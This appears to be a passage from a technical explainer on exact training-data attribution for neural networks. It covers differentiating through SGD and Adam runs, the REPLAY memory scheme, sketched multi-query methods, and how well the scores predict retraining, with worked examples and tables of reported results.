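Along a direction with curvature λ, each factor is 1 − ηλ. If the curvature is negative, the factor is greater than 1, so a displacement that the example caused grows along that direction instead of fading. Even a factor of 1.01, compounded over 1,000 steps, multiplies the displacement by about 21,000.

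The same formula shows how the approximate methods relate to the exact score. TracIn drops the factors altogether. If every step uses all the data, the learning rate is constant and the parameters sit at a minimum, the factors are identical and the terms form a geometric series:

η Σ (I − ηH)ᵏ = (I − (I − ηH)ᵀ) H⁻¹, with k from 0 to T − 1

The superscript T on the right is the number of steps, not a transpose. As training goes on, the power of I − ηH shrinks to zero in directions of positive curvature, leaving H⁻¹, which gives the classical influence function. SOURCE keeps this term but replaces the power with an exponential.

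### Two steps by hand

Suppose the model is a single parameter θ that starts at 0, the loss on a value x is ½(θ − x)², and the learning rate is 0.1. Training takes one step on x = 1 and then one on x = 3. The measurement is ½(θ − 2)².

The forward run goes as follows.

- At θ_0 = 0, the gradient for x = 1 is −1, so θ_1 = 0.1.
- At θ_1 = 0.1, the gradient for x = 3 is −2.9, so θ_2 = 0.39.

The backward pass starts from the gradient of the measurement at the final parameter.

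- Δ_2 = 0.39 − 2 = −1.61.
- The contribution of x = 3 is −0.1 × (−2.9) × (−1.61) = −0.4669.
- The second derivative of the loss is 1, so Δ_1 = (1 − 0.1) × (−1.61) = −1.449.
- The contribution of x = 1 is −0.1 × (−1) × (−1.449) = −0.1449.

Both scores are negative because extra weight on either example moves θ closer to 2 and lowers the measurement. The next table compares the scores with the effect of removing each example and rerunning the two steps.

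| Example | Exact score | Predicted change | Real change | Score if curvature is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −0.1449 | +0.1449 | +0.1490 | −0.1610 |
| x = 3 | −0.4669 | +0.4669 | +0.5090 | −0.4669 |

The last column leaves out the factor 1 − 0.1. This makes no difference for x = 3, since no step comes after it, but it overstates the effect of x = 1. The first step moves θ up by 0.1, closer to 3, so the second step raises θ by slightly less and only 0.09 of the 0.1 remains. TracIn, with a checkpoint before each step, gives −0.200 and −0.551. It leaves out the same factor and also takes the gradient of the measurement before each step, when θ is further from 2 than at the end.

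This example is small enough to check without the recursion. Writing out the two updates with general weights gives

θ_2 = 0.1w_1 + 0.3w_2 − 0.01w_1w_2

At w_1 = w_2 = 1 the slopes are 0.09 and 0.29, and multiplying them by −1.61 gives the two scores. Removing either example changes θ_2 by exactly the predicted amount, −0.09 or −0.29. The predicted and real changes in the measurement differ only because the measurement is a nonlinear function of θ_2. In a neural network, the parameters are also a nonlinear function of the example weights, so the predicted parameters are inexact too.

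### Adding Adam's running averages

With g_t for the weighted batch gradient, and with squares, quotients and roots taken separately for each parameter, Adam's standard update is

m_{t+1} = β₁m_t + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_{t+1} = β₂v_t + (1 − β₂)g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t m̂_{t+1} / (√(v̂_{t+1} + ε_root) + ε)

The first average, m, is called the first moment, and v the second moment. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both start at zero: m̂_{t+1} is m_{t+1}/(1 − β₁^{t+1}), and v̂_{t+1} is v_{t+1}/(1 − β₂^{t+1}). The constants ε and ε_root keep the denominator away from zero. (The formula printed in the MAGIC paper has the two moments the wrong way round and an extra factor of g_t.)

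Differentiating through Adam requires expanding the state to (θ, m, v), which has three times as many numbers as the parameters alone. The recursion stays the same, except that the sensitivity now has three parts, which measure how the final result depends on the current parameters θ and on the running averages m and v. Ilyas and Engstrom set β₁ to 0.95 and β₂ to 0.975 for their language models, so half of an example's direct contribution to m remains after about 14 steps, and half of its direct contribution to v remains after about 27.

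The second moment in Adam also makes an example's effect on the parameters at its own step depend on the other examples in the batch. The derivative of g_t² with respect to w_i is 2g_t∇ℓ_i, where g_t is the gradient of the whole batch. Under SGD, the effect at that step depends only on the example itself.

Deng and colleagues use the same three-part state in their correction for AdamW, and show that the correction reduces to the SGD product when the running averages are switched off. Their method is still an approximation because it replaces each batch Hessian with an average of products of individual gradients and, for larger models, keeps only a random selection of parameters. MAGIC avoids both approximations by using Hessian-vector products.

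### One step under SGD and under Adam

If training consists of a single step, there is nothing to carry back, and the SGD recursion stops after its first contribution:

score of example i = −η ∇φ(θ_1) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_0)

This is a plain gradient dot product with no Hessian, much like one term of TracIn. Thrush and colleagues point out that this simplification fails for Adam, which adds further terms even for a single step.

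What those terms do follows from a short derivation for an optimiser in a fresh state, where m_0 and v_0 are both zero. After the correction for starting at zero, m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so parameter j moves by −ηu_j, where

u_j = g_j / (√(g_j² + ε_root) + ε)

Without the two small constants, u_j would be g_j divided by its own absolute value, which is 1 or −1. Every parameter would move by the same distance η, whatever the size of its gradient. A slight change in one example's weight would change the size of g_j but not its sign, so the update would stay the same and its derivative with respect to that weight would be zero.

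With the constants in place, the derivative of u_j with respect to g_j is

k_j = (ε + ε_root/r_j) / (r_j + ε)², where r_j = √(g_j² + ε_root)

and the score is a dot product in which each parameter has its own multiplier:

score of example i = −η Σ_j k_j ∂_jφ(θ_1) ∂_jℓ_i(θ_0)

Here ∂_j is the derivative with respect to parameter j. The table gives the multiplier for ε = 10⁻⁸ and ε_root = 10⁻⁹, the values that Thrush and colleagues used.

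| Size of the batch gradient g_j | Size of the update, as a share of η | Multiplier k_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31,600 |
| 0.00001 | 0.30 | 27,400 |
| 0.0001 | 0.95 | 870 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0011 |

Once the batch gradient is much larger than √ε_root, about 0.00003 here, the update saturates and the multiplier becomes very small. Parameters with a small batch gradient can therefore account for most of the score. The largest contributions come from parameters where individual examples have sizeable gradients that cancel in the batch. If every example has a tiny gradient for a parameter, that parameter contributes little despite its large multiplier.

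A batch of two examples shows how different the scores can be. Suppose there are two parameters and the measurement is their sum, so its gradient is (1, 1). Example A's gradient is (0.004, 0.003) and example B's is (0.006, −0.003), so the two gradients add up to (0.010, 0).

| Example | SGD score | Adam score | Predicted change under Adam | Real change under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.007η | −94.8η | +94.8η | +1.0η |
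| B | −0.003η | +94.8η | −94.8η | −1.0η |

Both examples lower the measurement under SGD, but B raises it under Adam. Adam moves the first parameter by a full step whichever example is present, so removing one doesn't change that step. The two gradients cancel for the second parameter, so removing either example makes Adam move that parameter a full step in the direction set by the other. The Adam scores have the right sign for both removals, while the SGD score has the wrong sign for B.

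The Adam scores also overestimate the effect of removal by a factor of about 95, even though each is a correct derivative. The update rises steeply near a gradient of zero and then flattens out, so its slope at zero is a poor predictor of the effect of a large change. Raising ε_root makes the steep region wider and less steep. With ε_root = 10⁻⁶, which Ilyas and Engstrom chose for Gemma-2B, the predicted change from removing A is 3.0η and the real change is 0.96η. Engstrom and colleagues added this constant because it also limits how large the derivatives can become. But they found that much larger values made the metagradient less stable, and chose ε_root together with the learning rate.

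The derivation fits the single-step experiments of Thrush and colleagues fairly closely. Their learning algorithm keeps no state between calls, so Adam should start each time with its averages at zero. β₁ and β₂ cancel out of the first step, and weight decay doesn't depend on the data weights, so it doesn't affect the derivative. How many parameters saturate depends on the scale of the loss. If the software averages the loss over a batch of 1,024 texts instead of summing it, every gradient is 1,024 times smaller and many more parameters fall into the steep region. The scale of the loss otherwise doesn't affect Adam's updates, but Engstrom and colleagues note that it does with ε_root.

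Saturation is most extreme on the first step. An example's gradient enlarges both m, which lengthens Adam's step, and v, which shortens it. With a fresh optimizer state, the two effects cancel almost completely. Later, the current gradient makes up only a fraction 1 − β₁ of m and 1 − β₂ of v. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, those fractions are 0.1 and 0.05, so if the gradients have been steady, the example's immediate effect through m is about twice its effect through v.

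### From tuning hyperparameters to scoring data

Differentiating through training comes from research on hyperparameters, the settings people choose before a run. Maclaurin and colleagues trace the idea to proposals by Bengio in 2000 and by Baydin and Pearlmutter in 2014, and to small-scale work by Domke in 2012. Their own method chained derivatives back through the whole run and saved memory by running SGD with momentum in reverse to recover its earlier states. In one experiment they tuned 800 learning rates, with separate rates for each layer's weights and biases at each of 100 steps.

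They also treated the training data as a hyperparameter. Starting from ten blank images with fixed labels 0 to 9, they adjusted every pixel to lower the trained model's loss on real handwritten digits. They noted that the same gradients could also adjust how much weight each example gets.

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) turned the calculation into an attribution method. The method estimates how the final parameters would differ if SGD had started from the same point and taken the same steps with one example missing. It stores the parameters, learning rate and batch at every step, then goes backwards through the run using Hessian-vector products. This gives the same product of I − η_t H_t factors as the formula above. Because the method estimates the effect of removing an example, its result is the negative of the exact score for SGD.

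They also bounded the error in the estimated effect on the parameters. For strongly convex losses, one bound holds however the parameters move. For other losses, their bound can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little about a long run. In experiments with 200 training examples, few enough to rerun SGD without each one in turn, they report that the method identified influential examples accurately. On two image datasets, removing the examples it flagged improved the trained models.

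For several years, memory requirements limited the approach to small models, short stretches of training or approximations. According to Thrush and colleagues, meta-learning research by Raghu and colleagues in 2021 and work by Engstrom and colleagues in 2025 made such gradients practical for language models. Engstrom and colleagues calculated them for models with up to two billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom then developed MAGIC by applying the same method to the data weights of a full fine-tuning run.

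### What "exact" covers

An exact score is exact for one training run, apart from errors that arise because computers round numbers and some GPU operations give slightly different results each time. Deng and colleagues found these errors small compared with the total error of the methods they tested.

An exact score isn't necessarily useful. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated standard training routines, the resulting metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the training setup. They looked for metasmooth routines, in which a small change in the data weights changes the metagradient only a little. For an image classifier, this involved replacing max pooling with average pooling, moving some normalisation layers and scaling down the final output. The scores are exact for the modified routine, but a model trained in the usual way may respond differently to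 the same data.

Ilyas and Engstrom also describe an easier fix, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The derivative then leaves out the effect of the data in those early steps. Scores computed through a fine-tuning run have the same limitation on a larger scale, because they leave out the effect of the text the model saw in pretraining.

The meaning of the score also depends on which training steps the weight applies to. In MAGIC, w_i multiplies the loss of example i every time the example appears. To choose training data, Engstrom and colleagues instead weighted every candidate at only one late step, such as step 2,800 of 3,125 for a model trained on images and captions. Their gradient is exact for adding a tiny amount of an example at that step, but they use it to decide whether to add or remove whole copies of the example, which can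 affect training at any point in the run.

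## What exact scores cost to compute

The backward recursion uses the states of a training run from the last step to the first, but training overwrites each state as it produces the next. Computing exact scores therefore requires storing all the states, recreating them later, or storing some and recreating the rest.

### The memory problem

Automatic differentiation normally keeps the result of every operation until the backward pass has used it. Differentiating through a whole training run this way means storing the result of every operation in every layer at every step. Engstrom and colleagues say this takes terabytes even for a toy network trained on handwritten digits.

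Going back one step at a time takes much less memory. The software stores only the optimiser's state at the start of each step, and recomputes the operations inside a step when it reaches that step. But Adam keeps three numbers per parameter, so each stored state for a model with two billion trainable parameters takes up 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a run of 1,000 steps takes up 24 terabytes.

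Maclaurin and colleagues avoided storing every training state by running training in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues decided against this because it doesn't work for SGD without momentum, and rounding errors cause problems even with momentum. Their algorithm, REPLAY, recreates states by training again. If training is deterministic, with the same batches, data augmentation and random numbers, one saved state is enough to recover any later one. A simple version saves every second state, which halves the storage and adds T/2 training steps to a run of T steps.

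REPLAY applies this idea recursively. It splits the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment into k shorter ones, and so on until it holds k consecutive states. After going backwards through those, it deletes them and moves to the segment before them.

### A run of eight steps

With k = 2, the saved states form a binary tree. The root is s_0, which covers the whole run. Its two children, s_0 and s_4, cover four steps each. The next level has s_0, s_2, s_4 and s_6, which cover two steps each, and the leaves are the eight states from s_0 to s_7. The backward pass uses the final state, s_8, only at the start, to compute the gradient of the measurement.

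| Stage | Training steps | States in storage | Steps differentiated, by starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 8, from s_0 to s_8 | s_0, s_4 | None |
| Replay 1 | 3, from s_4 to s_7 | s_0, s_4, s_6, s_7 | s_7, then s_6 |
| Replay 2 | 1, from s_4 to s_5 | s_0, s_4, s_5 | s_5, then s_4 |
| Replay 3 | 3, from s_0 to s_3 | s_0, s_2, s_3 | s_3, then s_2 |
| Replay 4 | 1, from s_0 to s_1 | s_0, s_1 | s_1, then s_0 |

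The procedure takes 16 training steps instead of eight and stores at most four of the eight states at once. Doubling the length of the run adds one level to the tree and one more stored state.

Ilyas and Engstrom give the general requirement as T + T log T training steps and log T stored states. These expressions describe how the requirement grows, and the exact count can be lower. With base-2 logarithms, the first expression gives 32 steps for a run of eight. REPLAY needs only 16 here, because each level of the tree replays half the run and the first run already produces s_4.

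A larger k means more storage and less retraining. For a run of 1,024 steps, the options look like this.

| Method | Most states held at once | Training steps, including the first run |
|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Save every 32nd state | 63 | 2,016 |
| Tree with k = 2 | 11 | 5,632 |

The middle option amounts to a tree with k = 32. It replays one segment of 32 steps at a time and keeps the segment's states until it has gone backwards through them. Quirke and colleagues offer a strategy of this kind in their Bergson library, alongside the original tree. This strategy's computation grows only in proportion to T, and its storage grows with √T. Bergson saves a checkpoint every √T steps by default, according to its documentation page *MAGIC Attribution*.

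### The cost of one pass

Differentiating through a training step requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary one. An ordinary backward pass usually accounts for about two thirds of the computation in a training step, so differentiating the whole run takes about as much computation as 1.3 to 2 training runs. Adding the first run and roughly one run's worth of replaying brings the total to between 3.3 and 4 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom report that in practice the total is 3 to 5 times the computation needed to train the model.

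The multiple is probably higher for anyone whose normal training is heavily optimised. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic or a closely related format, while most large models train in faster 16-bit formats. Fast training also relies on kernels, which are GPU programs written for one particular operation. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention without writing the full table of attention weights to memory. Engstrom and colleagues knew of no such kernel that supports the second backward pass, so their implementation uses slower, more general code.

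The images-and-captions model trains on batches of 4,096 pairs, and its loss compares every image in a batch with every caption. Differentiating this loss twice for the whole batch at once took more memory than the hardware had. Engstrom and colleagues instead put the images and captions through the network in smaller groups and recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass.

### Cheaper steps and larger models

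*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reduced the memory needed within each step. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation works from the output back to the inputs and has to keep the intermediate results. Forward mode carries the derivative along with the computation, so it can discard each result after using it. Standard software uses reverse mode for both derivatives in a Hessian-vector product. But because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying it by a vector from the left gives the same numbers as multiplying from the right, so one of the two derivatives can use forward mode and the answer is still exact.

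In a transformer, the standard method's memory for intermediate results grows with the number of layers, even when the software recomputes what it can, but with mixed modes it doesn't. Kemaev and colleagues tested mixed modes on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and three tasks, one of which learned a weight for each data point's loss. Memory for intermediate results fell by about 75% in most configurations and by over 90% in the best ones, and the time per update fell by a median of 12%.

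In a further comparison, the largest models, with up to 16 billion parameters, needed about 90% less memory on GPUs and 96% less on TPUs (Google's AI chips). But above a billion parameters, these savings are relative to a standard program that could not have run, because it would have needed more than ten times the available memory. The tests on the three tasks covered only two to eight training steps at a time. Mixed modes don't shrink the stored states, which are the main problem in a long run, so they would supplement REPLAY rather than replace it.

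The largest model in the published MAGIC experiments has seven billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, about 1,000 steps at their batch size, and scored every token for its effect on a test of biosecurity knowledge. They used Bergson, which contains the first open-source version of MAGIC. Bergson can split a model across several GPUs, which required a patch because PyTorch's standard code for moving pieces between GPUs could not be differentiated twice. According to Bergson's *Training* documentation page, the developers have not tested their trainer on a larger model.

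This run used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains only small matrices added to each layer. The optimiser's state then covers just the added matrices, so storing it takes little space. The Gemma-2B experiments by Ilyas and Engstrom also used LoRA. In both cases, training could change far fewer parameters than the model contains.

Long runs can also fail because the numbers grow too large to store. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch for 30,518 steps and tried to score all its data. During the backward pass, the sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a number starting near 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit value, about 3 × 10³⁸, after roughly 20,000 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the sensitivity made every score finite, but the LDS was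 only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, close to chance. More computing power would not have fixed the full run, because the growth comes from the training process itself. Lee and colleagues then switched to short stretches of training that started from saved checkpoints.

### One pass per measurement

A single backward pass scores every training example, but only for the measurement whose gradient it started from. Each measurement needs its own pass, however many examples there are. A larger dataset makes each pass longer because training takes longer.

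The average loss on 1,000 test texts is a single number, so one pass gives every training example's effect on it. Measuring the effects on each text's loss separately would take 1,000 passes. One pass is also enough to reward a whole batch of generated texts for their effect on a single target.

Unlike MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation before the first query. For one CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, or about 5 to 25 hours. If the total times for TRAK and EK-FAC stay about the same as queries are added, MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 images. The exact crossover depends on the settings, since TRAK takes longer when it averages over more models. Scoring all 10,000 test images separately with MAGIC would take 104 days on the same GPU.

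Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows. For many queries, they suggest approximate methods that store the training gradients once and reuse them.

### Fifty passes for 500 queries

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to score many queries with fewer passes. They arrange the exact scores in a matrix Y, with one row per query and one column per training example. An ordinary pass starts from one query's gradient and returns that query's row. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients returns the same weighted sum of rows.

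Suppose two queries have exact scores of (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2) for three training examples. A pass that starts from the sum of the two queries' gradients returns u = (4, 2, 2). The best estimate of each query's scores using u alone is their projection onto u, which is the multiple of u closest to them. The coefficient of u is the dot product of the query's scores with u, divided by 24, the dot product of u with itself.

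| Query | Exact scores | Dot product with u | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1, 0) | 14 | (2.33, 1.17, 1.17) |
| Second | (1, 1, 2) | 10 | (1.67, 0.83, 0.83) |

The backward pass returns only u, not the two dot products. Chen and colleagues compute those with a forward pass, an idea they credit to a 2026 paper by Sam Gunn. The forward pass follows training in its normal order and tracks how the final parameters would change if the data weights shifted slightly in the direction u. The dot product of that change with a query's gradient is the missing dot product for that query, so one forward pass is enough for every query. With more passes, each row's estimate becomes its projection onto all the measured combinations together.

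The results depend on which combinations are measured. Chen and colleagues propose two methods for choosing them. MAGE is designed to reconstruct Y with the smallest total squared error. The ideal combinations come from Y itself, which isn't known in advance, so MAGE uses the query gradients instead. It takes the dot product of every pair of gradients and uses the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which are the combinations with the most gradient in common.

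SPELL is meant to preserve the LDS, an average in which every query counts equally, however large or small its scores are. It therefore divides each row by its estimated length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores). It estimates the lengths from the combinations measured so far, and follows MAGE for the first ten of 50 passes because there are too few measurements to estimate them well. It also sets a minimum length, so that a row whose length is badly underestimated can't dominate the next choice.

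Chen and colleagues tested both methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. For comparison, they computed the full matrix and retrained each model 300 times, each time with a random 1% of the data removed. The table gives the results for 500 queries. The relative error is the size of the error across the whole matrix divided by the size of the matrix.

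| Method | Passes | Relative error, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | Relative error, TinyStories | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| The first 50 queries | 50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.995 |

SPELL has the best LDS of the methods that use less compute, but with 50 backward passes, a tenth of the full set, its LDS is less than two fifths of the full set's. Doubling the number of passes to 100 raises its LDS to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on TinyStories. Using 50 backward passes reduces compute by less than a factor of ten, because each one comes with a forward pass.

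A better selection rule would probably not help much. Chen and colleagues also tried an ideal version that used the full matrix to choose the best 50 directions after scaling all rows to the same length, but it reached only 0.39 and 0.46. The scores for 500 queries evidently have too little in common for 50 combinations to represent them accurately.

### Why a small error can hide poor rankings

MAGE has a much lower reconstruction error than SPELL on CIFAR-10, but its LDS is worse. For example, suppose there are two queries, whose rows of Y have lengths 100 and 1. A method that recovers the first row perfectly and sets the second to zero has a relative error of 1%. But it predicts nothing about the second query, so its average LDS is at most 0.5.

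Real rows differ even more in length. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the longest row was hundreds of millions of times as long as the shortest, and the quarter of queries with the longest rows held 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 passes, MAGE had a relative error of 0.0045 for the whole matrix, but its average error per query, relative to that query's own row, was 0.447.

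| CIFAR-10 queries, by row length | LDS with MAGE | LDS with SPELL | LDS with all exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Second quarter | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Third quarter | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The last column shows that exact scores work almost as well for queries with short rows as for the others, so these queries are not just too noisy to predict. MAGE, however, uses few of its passes on them. That may be acceptable when the aim is to find the data with the largest total effect, but SPELL is the better choice for predicting how each test item would respond to retraining.

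One can check for this imbalance before running any of the passes for exact scores. Ranking queries by the length of their gradients gave almost the same order as ranking them by row length, with a correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on TinyStories. Computing a query's gradient takes only one ordinary backward pass through the trained model.

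## How well exact scores predict retraining

Exact scores predict the effect of random removals almost perfectly in short training runs, but in long runs they can fail completely.

### Tests on short runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier and two language models. They used the single-model setting, with all randomness fixed, and retrained each model after removing random subsets of 1% to 20% of the data. The table gives the LDS for 1% removals.

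| Model | Training data | Measurements | MAGIC | Best of TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 test images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 chunks of WikiText, 4 epochs | Loss on 50 test texts | Near 1 | Below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 270,679 instruction examples | Loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.97 | No better than chance |

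The predicted losses were also the right size, which the LDS does not measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

The LDS fell as the removals got larger, because the straight-line prediction is less accurate further from normal training. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that MAGIC is in a sense optimal among linear predictors. It is almost perfect for small removals, and the error for larger ones comes from curvature that no straight line can follow. (A line fitted to the results of large removals could still do better on those.)

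When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, the LDS of the exact scores fell from 0.91 to 0.78 for ResNet-9 but stayed above 0.99 for the language model fine-tuned on TinyStories. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that the language model started from a pretrained checkpoint, while ResNet-9 started from random parameters.

Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with their own software and added SOURCE and TrackStar, which the original comparison left out. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to save storage.

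| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The advantage of exact scores therefore does not depend on one group's code. But these runs were short. The ResNet-9 run in the original test lasted 600 steps, with batches of 1,000 images, and the GPT-2 run in the replication lasted fewer than 300 steps.

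The largest check so far is also less strict. Quirke and colleagues scored the fine-tuning data of their seven-billion-parameter model, removed the 10% of tokens ranked most helpful for the biosecurity test, and retrained the model. Loss on that test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random. The top-ranked tokens clearly mattered, but comparing two retrained models can't show whether the scores correctly predicted how much removing them would raise the loss.

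### Making training smooth

These results depend on training that responds roughly in proportion to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom explain this with a doubling test. If a tiny increase in one data weight changes the measurement by some amount, an increase twice as large should change it by roughly twice as much. Many standard training routines fail this test, and when they do, no method that adds up a fixed score for each example can predict retraining well.

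Engstrom and colleagues measure metasmoothness with three training runs. The first is normal, the second changes the training set-up by a small step in a random direction, and the third changes it by two such steps. Each parameter of the trained model therefore changes twice, from the first run to the second and from the second to the third. In smooth training, the two changes should usually have the same sign. The measure is an average over parameters, counting each as +1 if its two changes have the same sign and −1 if they don't, weighted by the parameter's net change from the first run to the third.

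A made-up model with three parameters shows the calculation.

| Parameter | First run | Second run | Third run | Signs of the two moves | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Agree | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Agree | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Disagree | 0.2 |

The metasmoothness is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2)/1.2, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation doesn't use metagradients, so numerical errors in computing them can't distort it. But a parameter that jumps and then returns to its starting value has a net change of zero, so it drops out of the average even though it didn't change smoothly.

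The team used this measure to compare versions of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Their random step changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the data weights. It helped to scale down the final output, widen the network, and put batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through the network, before each nonlinear function instead of after it. Batch size also mattered. Ilyas and Engstrom made similar changes to the ResNet-9 they used for MAGIC. They widened the network, scaled the final layer by 0.04, and used log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth approximation of taking the maximum.

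These changes slightly reduce accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues found that the most accurate versions were not always smooth, but the smoothest ones came close to the best accuracy. The smoother versions also had more useful metagradients. When the team used metagradients to alter training images to raise the validation loss, the loss rose more in smoother versions.

For language models, smoothness also depends on ε_root, the constant that limits the derivatives of Adam's update. In short stretches of training with Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model, ε_root = 0 gave infinite or undefined scores, and 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. But when they trained the model from scratch with 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², it never learned the arithmetic they wanted to study. Quirke and colleagues also call this constant sensitive, and used 10⁻⁶ for GPT-2 instead of the original experiment's 10⁻⁸.

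Lee and colleagues' experiments also show how much it can help to score only the later part of training, and what this leaves out.

### A full pretraining run

Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against exact scores for long runs. They trained models from scratch on half web text and half computer-generated arithmetic from four families.

- Worked examples solve a problem step by step in the format of the final test.
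- Primitive facts are unconnected single calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures describe a calculation in English sentences.
- Code traces write it as lines of a program.

The test has 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The training data include multiplying and then adding, but never the reverse. Models trained without the arithmetic data solved none of the problems, while the main model with 86 million parameters solved 189 and the one with 152 million solved all 200. The skill therefore came from the arithmetic data, whose source the team knew exactly. The team measured the loss on the correct answers and scored each block of 512 training tokens separately.

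When the team scored the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, nearly half of the scores overflowed. The rest went as high as 5.5 × 10³⁰, which can't be the effect of one block on a loss that is normally in single digits. Such a score may be a correct derivative for an infinitesimal change in a block's weight, but extrapolating linearly from it would be useless for predicting the effect of removing the block.

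Even with the sensitivity capped, the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22. Each figure comes from 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation. Capping also changes the calculation, so the capped scores were no longer exact. This repair didn't work, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether another optimiser or another way of controlling the backward pass would. None of the ε_root values they tried for the full run both allowed the model to learn arithmetic and kept the scores stable.

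### Short windows within a long run

The team then started from saved checkpoints, trained for a short window on new blocks, and scored only those blocks. For the 152-million-parameter model, they used four windows of 100 steps, with 512 blocks per step. To test each window, they removed a random 1% of its blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint, using 48 different subsets and eight test problems.

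| Window starts | Step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appears | 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| As it appears | 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| As it improves | 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Once it is mostly learned | 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

These are accurate predictions of very small effects. In the last window, the changes in loss had a standard deviation of about 0.000006 across the removals, about six times the limit of the computer's precision. If the seed varied between runs, the resulting noise would hide an effect of that size.

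The scores also explain changes in loss but not the jump in accuracy. Where the team checked the end of a window, the number of problems solved had changed by only a few. The model can get steadily closer to the right digits for some time before it starts to get whole answers right.

For comparison, the team scored the same blocks with a plain gradient dot product at each window's first checkpoint. The dot product's LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the larger model's windows, and between −0.08 and 0.10 on four of the smaller model's windows. MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same subsets. The dot product ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible, so someone inspecting the top examples could easily have thought it reliable. The team also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar but got no scores from either within its computing budget, so the comparison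 lacks a strong approximate method.

In the smaller model, the length of the window made a large difference.

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The three rows with 256 blocks suggest that accuracy falls as the window gets longer. Across all the experiments, however, batch size varied along with length. The windows with 512 blocks lasted only 25 steps, and one with 64 blocks had an LDS of 0.08. Lee and colleagues don't name either factor as the main cause because they never ran the smaller model for 100 steps with 512 blocks, which would have helped to separate the two.

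No window length is safe for every training set-up. The original ResNet-9 run was longer than the 400-step window that failed here, but its scores were accurate. Anyone using exact scores on a new set-up has to repeat the retraining test.

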